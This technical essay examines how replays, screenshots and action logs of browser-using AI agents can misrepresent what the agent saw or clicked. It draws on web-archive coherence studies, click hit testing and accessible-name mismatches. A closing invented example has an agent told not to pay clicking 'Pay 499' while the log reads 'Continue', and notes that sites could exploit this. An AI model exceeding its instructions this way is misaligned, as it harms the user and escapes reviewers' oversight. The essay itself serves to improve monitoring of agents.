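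Images can also show where an action log is wrong. AWS's system-level typing command skips any character outside basic ASCII. If an agent types "Zoë Müller", the log records the full name, but the field on the screen reads "Zo Mller". If the agent sends an unrecognised key name, AWS does nothing but still returns "SUCCESS". A reviewer with only the log would miss both errors.

But images and video don't record which element the agent clicked. If a page lists three printers, each with an "Add to basket" button, the reviewer has to work out from the pointer or the page's reaction which one the agent chose. There may be no pointer, because clicks sent through CDP don't move the system's mouse pointer. Playwright can draw one into the video, along with a box around the target element and a caption, which by default stay up for half a second. These marks are useful, but they come from the automation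 program, which identifies the target from the page's structure. An operator who adds them should check that they don't appear in the agent's own screenshots.

Video also misses any page state that the browser never drew. Suppose the shop's order form has a hidden field that adds €15 of insurance. The browser sends the field with the order and the customer is charged, but the video never shows the field. A DOM snapshot would record it, and so would a network log that keeps the content of requests. More commonly, the video misses text further down the page. An agent that reads the accessibility tree can act on a returns policy it never scrolled to, and a reviewer watching the video would not see the source of its decision.

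For the same reason, Browserbase exaggerates when it tells customers that its replays show "the exact frames" an agent saw. Some agents receive no images, and the others work from their own screenshots.

The argument therefore supports saving pixels, but it doesn't show that pixels alone are enough. Browserbase partly concedes this when it says that DOM replay can be "more semantically correct than video" in a controlled environment, and its dashboard shows network requests and console messages next to the video.

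Cloudflare (2026) made the opposite choice for a similar service, launching recordings based on rrweb on 15 April 2026, three months after Browserbase's announcement. Cloudflare describes them as lightweight and easy to inspect. A program can search such a file for every click on a particular node, which it can't do with a video. Neither company's decision is evidence of how accurate DOM replay is. To measure that, someone would have to run the same scripted sessions through both kinds of recorder, on pages whose every state is known in advance, and count the errors in each.

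## Whether the replayed page ever existed

Browserbase's old replays sometimes showed data from the day of viewing. A replay can combine text from the session with a picture from last week and a font from today, and still look like an ordinary web page. Web archive researchers have studied this problem for more than a decade, because an archive also assembles each old page from files it saved at different times.

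A replayed page is temporally coherent if all its parts existed together at the moment claimed for the page. Completeness means only that no part is missing. A page with an empty box in place of a picture can still be coherent, and the box shows the reviewer that something is missing. A complete page can show a combination of parts that never existed, with no visible gap to alert the reviewer.

### A weather page from 2004

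A publisher binds a book's photographs in with the text, but a browser fetches a web page's pictures only when someone opens the page. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014) use this comparison in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* to explain why the parts of an archived page can date from different times. An archive's crawler, the program that visits and saves pages, often collects a page's text first and its pictures hours or months later. The archive then labels the whole page with the time it saved the text.

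Their main example is a Weather Underground forecast that the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, saved on 9 December 2004 at 19:09:26 GMT. The text reports light drizzle, but the radar image next to it shows no clouds because the archive saved the image nine months later. The first author describes the example in WS-DL's *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Composite Mementos* (2015), a post on the blog of a web-archiving research group.

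| Part of the page | When the archive saved it | Distance from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising picture | 16 October 2004 | 1.8 months before |
| Site logo | 22 November 2004 | 18 days before |
| Text of the forecast | 9 December 2004, 19:09 | None |
| "Mostly cloudy" icon | 10 December 2004, 04:48 | 10 hours after |
| Radar image | About September 2005 | 9 months after |
| An advertising server's logo | 13 January 2013 | 8.1 years after |

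The page refers to 128 embedded files. The archive had no copy of 34 of them, and it collected the other 94 over a span of 8.3 years. A file collected long before or after the text may still be correct. The "mostly cloudy" icon, for example, was probably the same file for years, so it hardly matters when the crawler collected it. But other files change often, and one saved even seconds after the text could already have changed.

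### Testing a part by its dates

The framework's test compares three times. T₀ is when the archive saved the page's text, Tᵢ is when it saved the embedded file, and L is when the file last changed, according to the "Last-Modified" date that many web servers send. The file is shown to be coherent with the page if

L ≤ T₀ ≤ Tᵢ

The file last changed at or before the page's capture time, T₀, and the crawler fetched it at or after T₀. The server therefore had the same version of the file from that last change until the fetch, including at T₀.

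*Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, a set of conference slides by Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), includes a picture that last changed on 14 February 2003 and was archived on 7 February 2006. The picture passes the test for any page saved between those dates. On the weather page, the "mostly cloudy" icon passes if it last changed before 19:09:26 on 9 December. The radar image fails because the server changed it after that time.

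Archives often have less evidence than this, so the framework has five states:

| Evidence about the embedded file | State |
|---|---|
| It passes the date test, or the archive saved it in the same second as the page | Prima facie coherent |
| It changed after the page's capture, and the archive saved it later still | Prima facie violative |
| The archive saved it before the page, and the server gave a last-modified date | Possibly coherent |
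| The archive saved it before or after the page, and the server gave no such date | Probably violative |
| The archive has no copy | Undefined |

"Prima facie" means on the face of the evidence, which here comes from web servers. Some servers send the current time as the last-modified date for every file, and some change a file without updating its date. Ainsworth and colleagues consider both faults rare. Far more often, a server sends no last-modified date, usually because it generates the file on request. Such files, which might include a current price or stock level, are also the most likely to change.

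If the archive has identical copies of a file from before and after the page's capture, the framework counts them as coherent even without a last-modified date. The file could have changed and then changed back, but that is unlikely for most pictures.

### How many archived pages pass

In their 2015 study, Ainsworth and colleagues sampled 4,000 web addresses, of which 2,756 had at least one archived copy. They took one copy per month of each, which gave 82,425 usable pages with 1,623,127 embedded files. The archives held about 82% of these files.

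They rebuilt every page from a single archive and again from a pool of 15 archives. They tried two rules for choosing among saved copies of a file. The "minimum distance" rule selects the copy saved closest in time to the page. The "bracket" rule gives priority to a copy that passes the date test, even if another is closer.

According to the abstract of *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), at most 38.7% of the archived pages studied were coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Combining archives raised average completeness by 3.1% to 4.1% but reduced coherence.

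The slides, which predate the paper by four months, help to explain this trade-off. They give the following averages for a page's embedded files under the minimum distance rule:

| State of the embedded files | One archive | Several archives |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie coherent | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Possibly coherent | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| Probably violative | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Prima facie violative | 5.3% | 5.3% |
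| Missing | 23.9% | 19.8% |

Combining archives raised completeness by 4.1 percentage points. The share of "probably violative" files, which probably didn't belong to the page, grew by 2.8 points, or about two-thirds of that gain. The bracket rule did better. With one archive, it raised the share of files shown to be coherent from 41.0% to 54.7%. Much of that increase came from files that the other rule had left as "possibly coherent", so the bracket rule made some pages more accurate but only improved the evidence for others.

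These figures don't show that four in five archived pages would mislead a reader, because the test treats an invisible spacer image and a radar map alike. Ainsworth and colleagues left it to future work to determine which violations matter. Similarly, Brunelle, Kelly and colleagues (2014) point out that the proportion of missing files is a poor measure of damage to a page, because some files matter much more than others. They propose a damage rating that weights files by importance.

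An archived page with missing files can also replay incoherently, because replay software in the style of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine fills a gap with the nearest copy it can find, however distant in time. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) identifies missing files as a possible source of temporal violations.

### Pages that scripts assemble

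The violations become harder to notice when the substituted file contains text. Many sites first send a nearly empty page, then use a script to load the content from separate data files, often in JSON format. In *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023) studied CNN's front page, which began working this way on 24 April 2015. The Internet Archive's usual crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the page far more often than the data files.

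From then until 21 July 2016, almost 15,000 copies of the front page, or about 84% of those in the archive, had secondary stories that were more than two days too old or too new. The largest gap was 90 days. A copy dated 1 November 2015 shows stories from 6 January 2016. In a sample of 600 copies saved over roughly ten months, 45 had the same main headline. CNN's front page carried no date, so readers had nothing on the page to check the archive's date against.

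Copies of the data files became much more frequent after July 2016, and the problem nearly disappeared, with only 526 of the next 154,917 copies off by more than two days. Weigle and colleagues recommend crawling such pages with a real browser, which runs the scripts and saves the data files along with the page. This is slower, and archives can't yet do it for whole sites.

Scripts that run again during replay may also request files that the archive doesn't have, because they put the current time or a random number into the file's address. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025) describes archived advertisements that failed for this reason.

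Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2022) loaded 3,000 pages twice with the same device settings, and 52% requested at least one different address the second time. When they recorded pages as a desktop computer and replayed them as an iPhone using the Internet Archive's methods, 7% of requests failed on the median page and 36% on the page at the 95th percentile. Their own system, Jawa, reduced both figures to zero. It gives scripts the original device settings and ignores everything after the question mark when it matches addresses. On a shop's site, the characters after the question mark may identify the product, so a request could succeed but return the data for a different product.

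An archive must also edit a page's scripts so that they request files from the archive instead of the original server. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, tested 80,000 pages for which the archive had everything it needed. Their detector found that these edits alone caused missing content or broken functions on 15% of the pages, though about one in ten of its reports was wrong. Fixing a handful of bugs reduced the 15% to 9%. The sample excluded pages that failed for other reasons, so the overall failure rate would be higher.

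Even a complete copy of the network traffic doesn't guarantee an accurate replay. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Web Execution Bundles*, point out that browsers change too. Chromium would load an insecure script on a secure page before 2015 but has refused since, so such a page saved in 2010 behaves differently in a modern browser. They propose storing the files together with a timeline of what the browser did.

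DOM replay avoids most of these problems because the player never runs the page's scripts. An rrweb recording of CNN would already contain the headlines as text. Anything that the recording contains only as a link remains at risk.

### The printer price at three times (invented example)

Suppose the printer shop also displays a promotional picture with the price drawn into it, and the operator keeps rrweb's default of saving only the picture's address. The agent visits on 1 September. On 15 September, the shop puts a new picture at the same address, and a reviewer watches the replay on 22 September.

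| | Agent's screenshot, 1 September, 10:00:00 | DOM snapshot, 1 September, 10:00:03 | Replay, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the text | €189 | €204 | €204, from the snapshot |
| Price in the picture | €189 | €189 on the screen, but only the address in the file | €169, from the shop's server |

The reviewer sees €204 next to €169, which the shop never displayed together, and might reasonably accuse the agent of ignoring a cheaper offer. The date test catches the error if the player records when it fetched the picture and what date the server gave. The picture changed on 15 September, after the snapshot, so it is prima facie violative. If the shop had not changed it, the replay would be coherent even though the player fetched the picture three weeks late.

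The difference between the agent's screenshot and the snapshot is a separate matter, because both prices in the text were real but appeared three seconds apart. Even a coherent replay of the snapshot would not show the €189 that the agent saw.

A replayed page can contradict itself even when the replay is accurate. At 10:00:03, the live page showed €204 in the text and €189 in the picture, because the shop's script had updated only the text. A reviewer who finds two prices in a replay can't tell from the replay alone whether the live page showed both or the player combined them.

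Embedded frames carry a similar risk if the recording keeps a frame's address and the player loads it. The sandbox stops the frame's scripts, but a page that the server builds, such as a simple stock or weather panel, would show its content at the time of replay.

### How often linked files change

None of the archiving studies described here measures how quickly the pictures in agent recordings change. The closest parallel may be MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which stores every version of a page. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) describes how an old version of a page can appear with its current pictures, stylesheets and scripts, even though MediaWiki still stores the earlier ones.

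Studies of ordinary web addresses suggest that pages often disappear or change. In Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), about one in four sampled addresses no longer worked on the live web. The researchers checked only whether the server reported success, so they counted a page with entirely new content as working. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues compared page content in *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016) and found that it had changed for more than 75% of the web references in their sample of scholarly papers.

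Both studies concern whole pages, often over several years. A product picture loaded three weeks after a session is probably more reliable than a link in a ten-year-old citation, but an advertisement or a live chart could change within minutes. An operator who keeps recordings for a year as evidence should expect some links to fail and others to return different content.

### What an operator can do

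The most effective remedy is to save each file's bytes when the browser receives them. rrweb can optionally copy images into the recording, but browsers restrict this for images from other sites, as they do for canvases. A program using CDP can save the responses without this restriction, and Playwright's traces also store resources. The recorder should keep the response the browser used, because a second request might return a newer file.

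A replay also has to show saved content at the right moment. If a delivery map refreshes every ten seconds at the same URL, the recording needs each version and the time it appeared. A player that keeps only the last version will show it throughout the session. A player that runs the page's scripts again can also fail in the ways that Goel's and Hantke's teams describe.

The player can also refuse to fetch anything that isn't in the recording. In the example, an empty box replaces the €169 picture, so the reviewer knows something is missing, but blocking doesn't recover the €189 picture. Weigle and colleagues considered a similar rule for archived CNN pages that would stop the archive from loading data files dated far from the page itself, but they warn that many archived copies would lose much of their content.

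If the text, pictures and stylesheets have separate timestamps, a program can run the date test and mark the parts that fail. Since 2017, the Internet Archive has offered a panel that lists the dates of a page's embedded files. Weigle and colleagues found it hard to use on pages with hundreds of files, and the panel omits JSON files, which were the ones that mattered on CNN. A short warning next to a suspect picture would probably help a reviewer more than a full list. Web servers give dates only to the second, which is coarse for a page whose price changes two seconds after loading. The recorder should therefore use its own clock, to the millisecond.

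Operators may also want to show that nobody has altered a recording. The usual method is to calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any byte of a file changes, and compare it with a later one. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested this method on archived pages in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* and found it unsuitable. A replayed page can change without anyone tampering with it, for instance when the archive supplies a different copy of a picture. An operator should therefore hash the stored files, not the page that the player builds from them. Matching hashes would show that the files are unaltered, but not that they belonged together.

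If none of this is possible, the operator can at least label the record as a replay and disclose its known defects. *WebAnything* (2026), which turns real websites into practice environments for agents, compares its copies with historical versions of the sites. It describes its source text as derived from a replay rather than captured from the live page at the time, and discloses that its Apple and ESPN references have display defects. Without that disclosure, a reader could mistake an error in the reference for an error in the copy.

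### How agent recordings differ from web archives

The archives' figures can't serve as error rates for agent recordings. An archive's usual crawler requests a page's pictures separately, perhaps days after the text, whereas an agent's browser already has every picture it has displayed. Weigle and colleagues recommend crawling with a browser, which archives find too slow for whole sites. An agent's browser does something close to this during any session, so an operator who saves the page's contents as they arrive can avoid most of the kinds of mismatch found in the 2015 study.

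An operator who saves only links gives up this advantage and leaves the replay in a worse position than the Wayback Machine. The archive can choose between any copies it has from before and after the page was captured, but the player can get only the current one. Even that may be unavailable, because an agent is often logged in and the player is not. If a shop generates a QR code for one customer to collect a parcel, a later request for the code may return a login page or nothing.

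The date test shows which version of a file was on the server, but a reviewer needs to know which version was in the agent's browser. Browsers keep local copies of files and may display an old picture for hours after the shop has replaced it. The server's dates would then point to the new picture, although the agent saw the old one. To determine which picture the agent saw, the operator needs the browser's own copy of the file or a screenshot from the same moment.

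## Which element a click reached

Even a coherent recording of a page may not show which element a click reached. An agent that works from screenshots sends the browser a click's coordinates, and the browser runs a hit test to determine which element receives the click. Unless the operator saves the result, a reviewer has to repeat the test on whatever record of the page survives, and may get a different answer.

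### Four meanings of "the click"

Suppose a log says that the agent clicked "Add to basket" in the printer shop, but the consent banner was covering the button. The entry could refer to any of these:

| Possible meaning | In the printer shop | Where the information is at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The element the agent meant | "Add to basket" | The model's reasoning, if it names a target |
| The coordinates it sent | (840, 520) in the screenshot | The operator's program |
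| The element that received the event | The consent banner | The browser |
| The element whose handler acted | None, or the banner if any click closes it | The page's scripts |

A handler is a function that the page runs when an event occurs, and it often belongs to a different element from the one that received the event. If an "Add to basket" button contains a picture and the agent clicks the picture, the picture receives the event. The browser then passes the event up through the containing elements, and the button's handler runs when the event gets there. Some shops put one handler on the whole list of printers, and its code determines which printer the visitor clicked. For a click on a printer's picture, a log would contain "image" if it recorded the element that received the event and "list" if it recorded the element the handler belongs to.

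*TACTILE*, a set of tools for desktop agents, separates choosing a target, acting on it with the mouse or keyboard, and checking the result. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) argue that screenshot-driven agents combine these steps, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. The agent may have used an outdated observation, chosen the wrong element or converted its coordinates incorrectly.

### How a browser finds the target

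A page's script can find the element at a point by calling elementFromPoint, which returns the topmost element there, according to MDN's *Document*. O'Reilly's *elementFromPoint( )* gives the usual rule of thumb, which on modern pages applies only within a group of elements: the element with the highest z-index (a number that sets stacking order) is on top, and if two are equal, the later one in the source is. A menu with a z-index of 9,999 therefore stays beneath a banner if the panel around the menu ranks below the banner.

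An element's shape also affects whether a click reaches it. Chromium's tests cover rounded borders and images cropped by a clip path. If the "Add to basket" button has semicircular ends with a radius of 20 pixels, a point 3 pixels in and 3 pixels down from a top corner of its box is about 24 pixels from the centre of the curve, so a click there misses the button even though it is inside the box.

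A completely transparent element still receives clicks, so an invisible overlay can block a button that looks available. A page can also let clicks pass through a visible element by setting its "pointer-events" style to "none". The browser then tests whatever is underneath, so a "Sale" badge can cover part of a button without blocking it.

The function elementFromPoint doesn't look inside frames. If the payment form's frame starts at (400, 300) in the shop's page and the agent clicks at (620, 350), the function returns the frame. To find the card field, a program has to run a second lookup inside the frame at (220, 50), which the shop's own scripts can't do. The shop's page doesn't receive the click event either.

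A component's shadow DOM hides detail in a similar way. When a click reaches a date inside a date picker, listeners outside the component receive the whole picker as the target. Niwa (2015) argued that looking up the element at a given point should respect the same boundary. Some browsers offer this lookup inside the component's tree, but MDN's *ShadowRoot* warns that it is non-standard.

The standards have long left hit testing vague. In a comment on a proposed change to the DOM standard, van Kesteren (2024) suggested waiting "until someone actually defines hit testing". Le Hegaret (2026) announced in January that a change to the Pointer Events draft would bring in an algorithm from another specification, but the June edition of W3C's *Pointer Events* (2026) still treats normal hit testing as out of scope. Browsers also disagree on some results, as Warlow (2025) reported in *elementFromPoint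 and elementsFromPoint interop issues*. None of this matters much for a click in the middle of a large button, but a reviewer who repeats a hit test near an edge should use the same browser version as the agent.

### Converting a screenshot point (invented example)

Before looking up the element, the reviewer has to convert the logged point into CSS pixels, the unit in which browsers measure pages. Suppose the display measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and the operator's program shrinks each screenshot to 1280 by 720. The page starts 125 display pixels from the top, below the address bar. The display is scaled to 125%, so each CSS pixel spans 1.25 display pixels.

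For a screenshot point (x, y), the position in the viewport, which is the visible part of the page, is

xᵥ = (s·x − L) ÷ r

yᵥ = (s·y − T) ÷ r

Here s is the factor that restores the screenshot to full size, L and T are the page's left and top edges on the display, and r is the number of display pixels per CSS pixel. The agent clicks at (840, 520), so

xᵥ = (1.5 × 840 − 0) ÷ 1.25 = 1008

yᵥ = (1.5 × 520 − 125) ÷ 1.25 = 524

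If the agent has scrolled down 400 pixels, the same point is at (1008, 924) on the full page. According to W3C, a browser's click event has separate fields for the viewport and screen positions, and elementFromPoint takes the viewport position.

Liu and colleagues say agents commonly confuse screenshot pixels, high-resolution display pixels and screen coordinates. Reviewers can make the same mistake. If they pass elementFromPoint the display position, (1260, 780), it returns nothing because this viewport is only 764 pixels high, so the error is obvious. If they pass the screenshot position, (840, 520), they land 168 pixels too far left and probably get the wrong element, which is harder to notice.

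Even a correct conversion leaves a small error. One screenshot pixel covers 1.2 CSS pixels here, so a click at x = 841 converts to 1009.2. W3C requires some browsers to round click coordinates down, so the event would contain 1009. Hu (2020), in *Specify subpixel hit testing for Document.elementFromPoint() etc*, found at least three ways of deciding whether a point touches an element's box. The difference of 0.2 CSS pixels can therefore change which of two adjacent controls the click is matched to.

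### The banner and the smallest box

Suppose that the consent banner appears after the agent has taken its screenshot but before it clicks. The agent aims at the centre of a button that it could see at the time. These are the boxes when the click arrives:

| Element | Left to right | Top to bottom | Area in square pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent banner | 0–1536 | 464–764 | 460,800 |
| "Add to basket" | 920–1096 | 504–544 | 7,040 |

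Both boxes contain (1008, 524). A simple lookup picks the smallest box that contains the point, which is usually sensible because a button is smaller than the panel around it. Here it picks "Add to basket", but the browser's hit test picks the banner, which is on top, so the click doesn't add the printer to the basket.

A related function, elementsFromPoint, returns every element at the point instead of only the topmost one, according to Web Platform DX's *document.elementFromPoint() and document.elementsFromPoint()*. Its list would contain the banner and, below it, the button, so a reviewer could see both what received the click and what the agent was probably aiming at.

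When a banner covers a button, the effect of a click by reference, such as one on "ref_3", depends on how the tool carries out the command. If the tool sends a mouse click to the centre of the button's box, the banner intercepts it. If the tool calls the button's own click function, the button responds, although a person with a mouse couldn't have clicked it. The log entry could be identical in both cases.

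### A page that moves before the click

Now suppose there is no banner. The agent takes its screenshot at 0 milliseconds. At 1,500 milliseconds, the shop inserts a message, "Only 2 left", which pushes everything below it down by 56 pixels. The agent clicks at 1,800 milliseconds, and the message disappears at 3,500.

| Element | Top to bottom in the screenshot | Top to bottom at the click |
|---|---|---|
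| Checkbox for a two-year warranty | 452–484 | 508–540 |
| "Add to basket" | 504–544 | 560–600 |

Both elements have the same left and right edges as before. The click still lands at (1008, 524), but the warranty checkbox is now there. If the operator saved page snapshots at 0 and 4,000 milliseconds, both show "Add to basket" at that point, so either one would lead a reviewer to the wrong element. If the snapshots include the state of form controls, a careful reviewer might notice that the later one shows a ticked warranty box and an empty basket.

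When a layout shift puts a different element under a stationary pointer, W3C requires the browser to send events for the pointer leaving the old element and entering the new one, although the browser may delay them. It doesn't send a move event, because the pointer hasn't moved, so a recorder that logs only pointer movements will miss the shift.

Checking the control's position just before clicking, as OpenAI's sample code does, leaves less time for the page to move before the click, but the page can still move in that time.

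### Press and release

A click consists of a press and a release, which can have different targets. If they do, under W3C's rule, the click goes to the nearest element that contains both. Orvell (2025) explains a case in which someone pressed on one box and released on another, and the click went to the container around them. A browser test on Searchfox checks for the same result with two buttons.

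If the "Only 2 left" message appeared between the press and the release, neither the warranty checkbox nor "Add to basket" would receive the click, although the action log would show an ordinary click. Automation programs usually send the press and release very close together, so an unrelated change is unlikely to happen between them. But the press itself can move the page. If the agent has just typed in a field, pressing elsewhere removes focus from it, and the shop may then display an error message above the button that pushes the button out from under the pointer.

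Some pages override the hit test with pointer capture, which lets a control such as a price slider keep receiving the pointer's events after the pointer has moved off it. The click at the end of the drag also goes to the slider, whatever is under the pointer.

The type of input can also change which element receives a click. *Clarify touch/pen click target* describes a test by sb3nder in which a script hid a button just as the pointer came up. The button still received the click from a mouse, as the standard requires, but a click from touch or a pen went to the body of the page. An agent that taps in a phone-sized browser could therefore reach a different element from one that uses a mouse, even at the same point on the same page.

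### Four ways to identify the target

| Method | With the banner | With the layout shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the target from the DOM event | Banner | Warranty checkbox | Needs a recorder in every frame, and may show only the outside of a component |
| Run a hit test just before sending the click | Banner | Warranty checkbox, unless the page moves after the test | Misses pointer capture and changes before the release |
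| Look up the point in a saved tree | "Add to basket", if the smallest box wins | "Add to basket" | Positions may be out of date, and the tree may lack the stacking order |
| Infer the target from images | Banner, if a frame shows it | Warranty checkbox, if a frame shows it | Misses transparent overlays and ignored elements |

The DOM event's target is the best evidence of which element a click reached because the browser determines it after any pointer capture and after the release. rrweb saves the target as a node number. Playwright's traces can also highlight the node and the exact click position, according to Playwright's *Trace viewer*.

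A script can create a click event without any input from the agent, but the browser marks that event as untrusted. A keyboard can also produce a click event, for example when the agent presses the space bar on a checkbox. W3C requires keyboard-produced clicks to have a pointer ID of −1 and an empty pointer type, and reviewers should ignore the pointer's position for these events. A page's scripts, malicious or not, can stop an event before it reaches the recorder, so the recorder should attach its listener before they run.

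A saved tree can support a more accurate lookup than the smallest-box rule. CDP's page snapshot can include the order in which Chrome painted the elements and their pointer-events styles, and a lookup that used both would find the banner. It would still give the wrong answer for the layout shift unless the snapshot showed the layout at the time of the click.

None of these methods shows which handler acted. A program using CDP can list an element's handlers, but sites built with React and similar frameworks often attach theirs near the top of the page structure, so the list may contain only a single catch-all entry. The page's response is usually more informative. If the event reached "Add to basket" and the browser sent a basket request 20 milliseconds later, the handler probably worked.

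### OpenCUA's likeliest box

In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify the clicked element after each click, on a large scale. Their AgentNet Tool records people doing tasks on their own computers, as training material for agents. It captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals and accessibility trees, and a browser plug-in saves the HTML of websites. Because the tool gets clicks from mouse-monitoring software, it starts with coordinates and has to work out the element.

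For each click, the tool searches the accessibility tree or the HTML for the box the person most likely clicked, then extracts the text inside. If there isn't enough text, as is presumably the case for an icon with no label, a GPT model predicts what the element was. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the tool ranks overlapping boxes, so it's unclear whether it would choose the banner in the printer shop.

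The tool shows the extracted text to the person who performed the task, alongside a video clip and the accessibility tree, so that they can check the action. This is a useful safeguard because people often remember what they meant to click. It is less likely to catch a click that reached a different element from the one intended, because the label "Add to basket" would match what the person remembers.

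The still image that the dataset pairs with a click is also unsuitable as evidence of which element the click reached. Wang and colleagues take the image from before the mouse starts moving toward the control, because a pointer already resting on a button would reveal the target to a model in training. A banner that appears while the mouse is moving would be missing from that image, though the full video should show it.

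Published error rates for this kind of lookup are hard to find. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of up to 83% for identifying applications and websites and over 96% for sorting tasks by subject, but their description of element localisation includes no figure. Even a low error rate would matter at AgentNet's scale. It has 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps, and around 60% of actions are clicks, or about 250,000 in total. If the lookup were wrong 1% of the time, people would have to catch about 2,500 wrong labels.

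Their benchmark, AgentNetBench, gives an agent credit for a click if the predicted point falls inside a box around the correct target. This is reasonable for still images, where no browser receives the click, but it measures only whether the agent aimed at the right place, not which element the click reached. Liu and colleagues report that their tools raised the task success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent from 41.1% to 50.0%. Better targeting may have contributed, but that rate doesn't show how many clicks missed.

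An operator could measure the error rate with fairly little effort by saving the event target for a few thousand clicks and running the lookup on the same clicks. Testing only clicks on ordinary static pages would probably understate it, so the sample should include banners, menus and pages that are still loading.

### What to save at the moment of the click

| What to save | Why a later lookup may not recover it |
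|---|---|
| The event's target and the elements that contain it | The page may move, remove or replace them within milliseconds |
| The targets of the press and the release | The click's own target doesn't show that they differed |
| All elements at the point, in stacking order, with their boxes | A saved tree may lack the order or come from another moment |
| The point in the viewport, with the screenshot's scale, the page's position on the display, the zoom and the scroll position | The logged coordinates fit several conversions |
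| The input type and whether the browser marked the event as trusted | A mouse click, a tap, a key press and a script can leave similar traces |
| The screenshot or page reading from which the agent chose its target | A newer image may show a layout that the agent never received |

For a click inside a frame or a component, the recorder has to save the inner target as well, because the outer page either receives an event that identifies only the container or receives no event. If the operator saves a page snapshot from the same moment, a reviewer can look up the target's accessible name.

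The browser has no information about which element the agent meant to click. The operator can ask the model to name its target before each click and save the answer with the coordinates. In the layout-shift example, the record would then list "Add to basket" as the stated target and the warranty checkbox as the actual one, and a program could flag the mismatch before the agent placed the order.

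## Accessible names and the labels people see

A reviewer who knows which element a click reached still needs a readable description of it. An identifier like "Node 41" means little, so logs and checking programs often give the element's role and accessible name, as in `click button "Continue"`. But that name can differ from the words on the button. Most of the evidence on this mismatch comes from accessibility work, because it has affected people who use screen readers or voice control for years.

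### How a browser computes the name

An element has one accessible name, though several pieces of text may compete for it. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, sets the order in which browsers consider them. The browser first checks that the element's role allows a name and that the element isn't hidden. It then uses the first of these sources that contains any text:

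| Order | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other elements that the developer points to with aria-labelledby | A heading elsewhere on the page |
| 2 | aria-label, a string in the element's markup | "Continue" |
| 3 | The ordinary HTML label | A form field's label or a picture's alt text |
| 4 | The text inside the element, for roles that allow it | The words on a button |
| 5 | The tooltip | The title attribute |

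Take this invented button:

`<button aria-label="Continue" title="Next step">Pay <b>499</b></button>`

The element has no aria-labelledby, so the browser takes its accessible name, "Continue", from the aria-label. If the developer deleted the aria-label, the name would be "Pay 499", without the bold type, because a name is a plain string. The browser would use the tooltip only if the developer deleted that text too.

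When a label contains a field, the field's value becomes part of the labeled control's accessible name. Suppose a checkbox is labeled "Remind me in 3 days" and the 3 is in a text field. If an agent changes the 3 to 5, the checkbox's name becomes "Remind me in 5 days", and a reviewer who searches the log for the old name will miss later clicks on the checkbox.

The draft defines "hidden" more narrowly than a reviewer might expect. Text that a stylesheet removes with "display: none" doesn't count toward an accessible name unless aria-labelledby points to it, but text that is fully transparent, off the screen or behind another object does. W3C notes that such text can name something on the screen, so a visible button may have a name made up entirely of words that nobody could see. The working group is still discussing when to put spaces between text from neighbouring elements, so a reviewer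 searching for "Pay 499" should also try "Pay499".

### The Label in Name rule

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which many accessibility laws rely on, include a rule called Label in Name, which requires a control's accessible name to contain any text in its visible label, including text shown as an image. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the rule is mainly for people who control a computer by voice. Someone who sees a button labeled "Pay 499" and says "click Pay 499" will get no response if the button's accessible name is "Continue".

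A page can follow this rule and still mislead a reviewer, because the name can contain extra words. A button that shows "Search" can harmlessly have the name "Search for a value", but one that shows "Delete" could have the name "Delete draft" even though it deletes the whole account. The name can also leave out text in brackets. A button that shows "Subscribe (€12 a month)" can have the name "Subscribe", provided the page gives software the price in another way, such as the accessible description. If the stored tree has names but no descriptions, it won't include the price.

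The rule also counts only text inside or right next to a control as its label. If "Total: €204" is a heading above a "Confirm" button, "Confirm" is an acceptable name, and a log of names won't include the amount.

### Five kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | Markup | On the screen | Accessible name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | `<button><svg>…</svg></button>` | A picture of a bin | None |
| Name unlike the visible text | `<button aria-label="Continue">Pay 499</button>` | "Pay 499" | "Continue" |
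| Name not updated | `<button aria-label="Pay €189">Pay €204</button>` | "Pay €204" | "Pay €189" |
| Text only in an image | `<a href="/deal"><img src="deal.png" alt="Offer"></a>` | "Printer €169, today only" | "Offer" |
| Several elements with one name | `<button>Add to basket</button>`, once per printer | Three identical buttons | "Add to basket", three times |

A DOM recording, unlike a single snapshot, can show whether a button's accessible name was wrong from the start or became wrong when a script changed the button's text. In the second case, the recording will contain a text change inside the button and no matching change to the aria-label.

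Mismatches like the one in the second row occur in practice. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a course website whose logo button showed "EpochHistory, in context", presumably a brand name and a slogan run together. The button's accessible name was "Go to course catalog", which is a fair description of what it does, but a reviewer wouldn't find those words in a screenshot.

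### "Continue" on a payment button (invented example)

Suppose an operator tells an agent to fill in a hotel booking but not to pay. The whole checkout is on one page, with one button at the bottom. At each step, a script changes the button's visible text but leaves its aria-label as "Continue". On the last step, the button shows "Pay 499", and the agent clicks it and pays for the room. The log records this action as `click button "Continue"`, so a reviewer with only the log would probably approve the run.

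Whether the agent disobeyed depends on what it received. If it was working from the accessibility tree, it read "Continue" and may have had no warning that the click would cost anything. If it was working from a screenshot, it could see "Pay 499" and clicked anyway. In that case, the logging software added the word "Continue" when it looked up the accessible name afterwards. The log entry is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to check the saved request to the model. A dishonest site could also create this mismatch to get an agent that reads the tree to agree to something.

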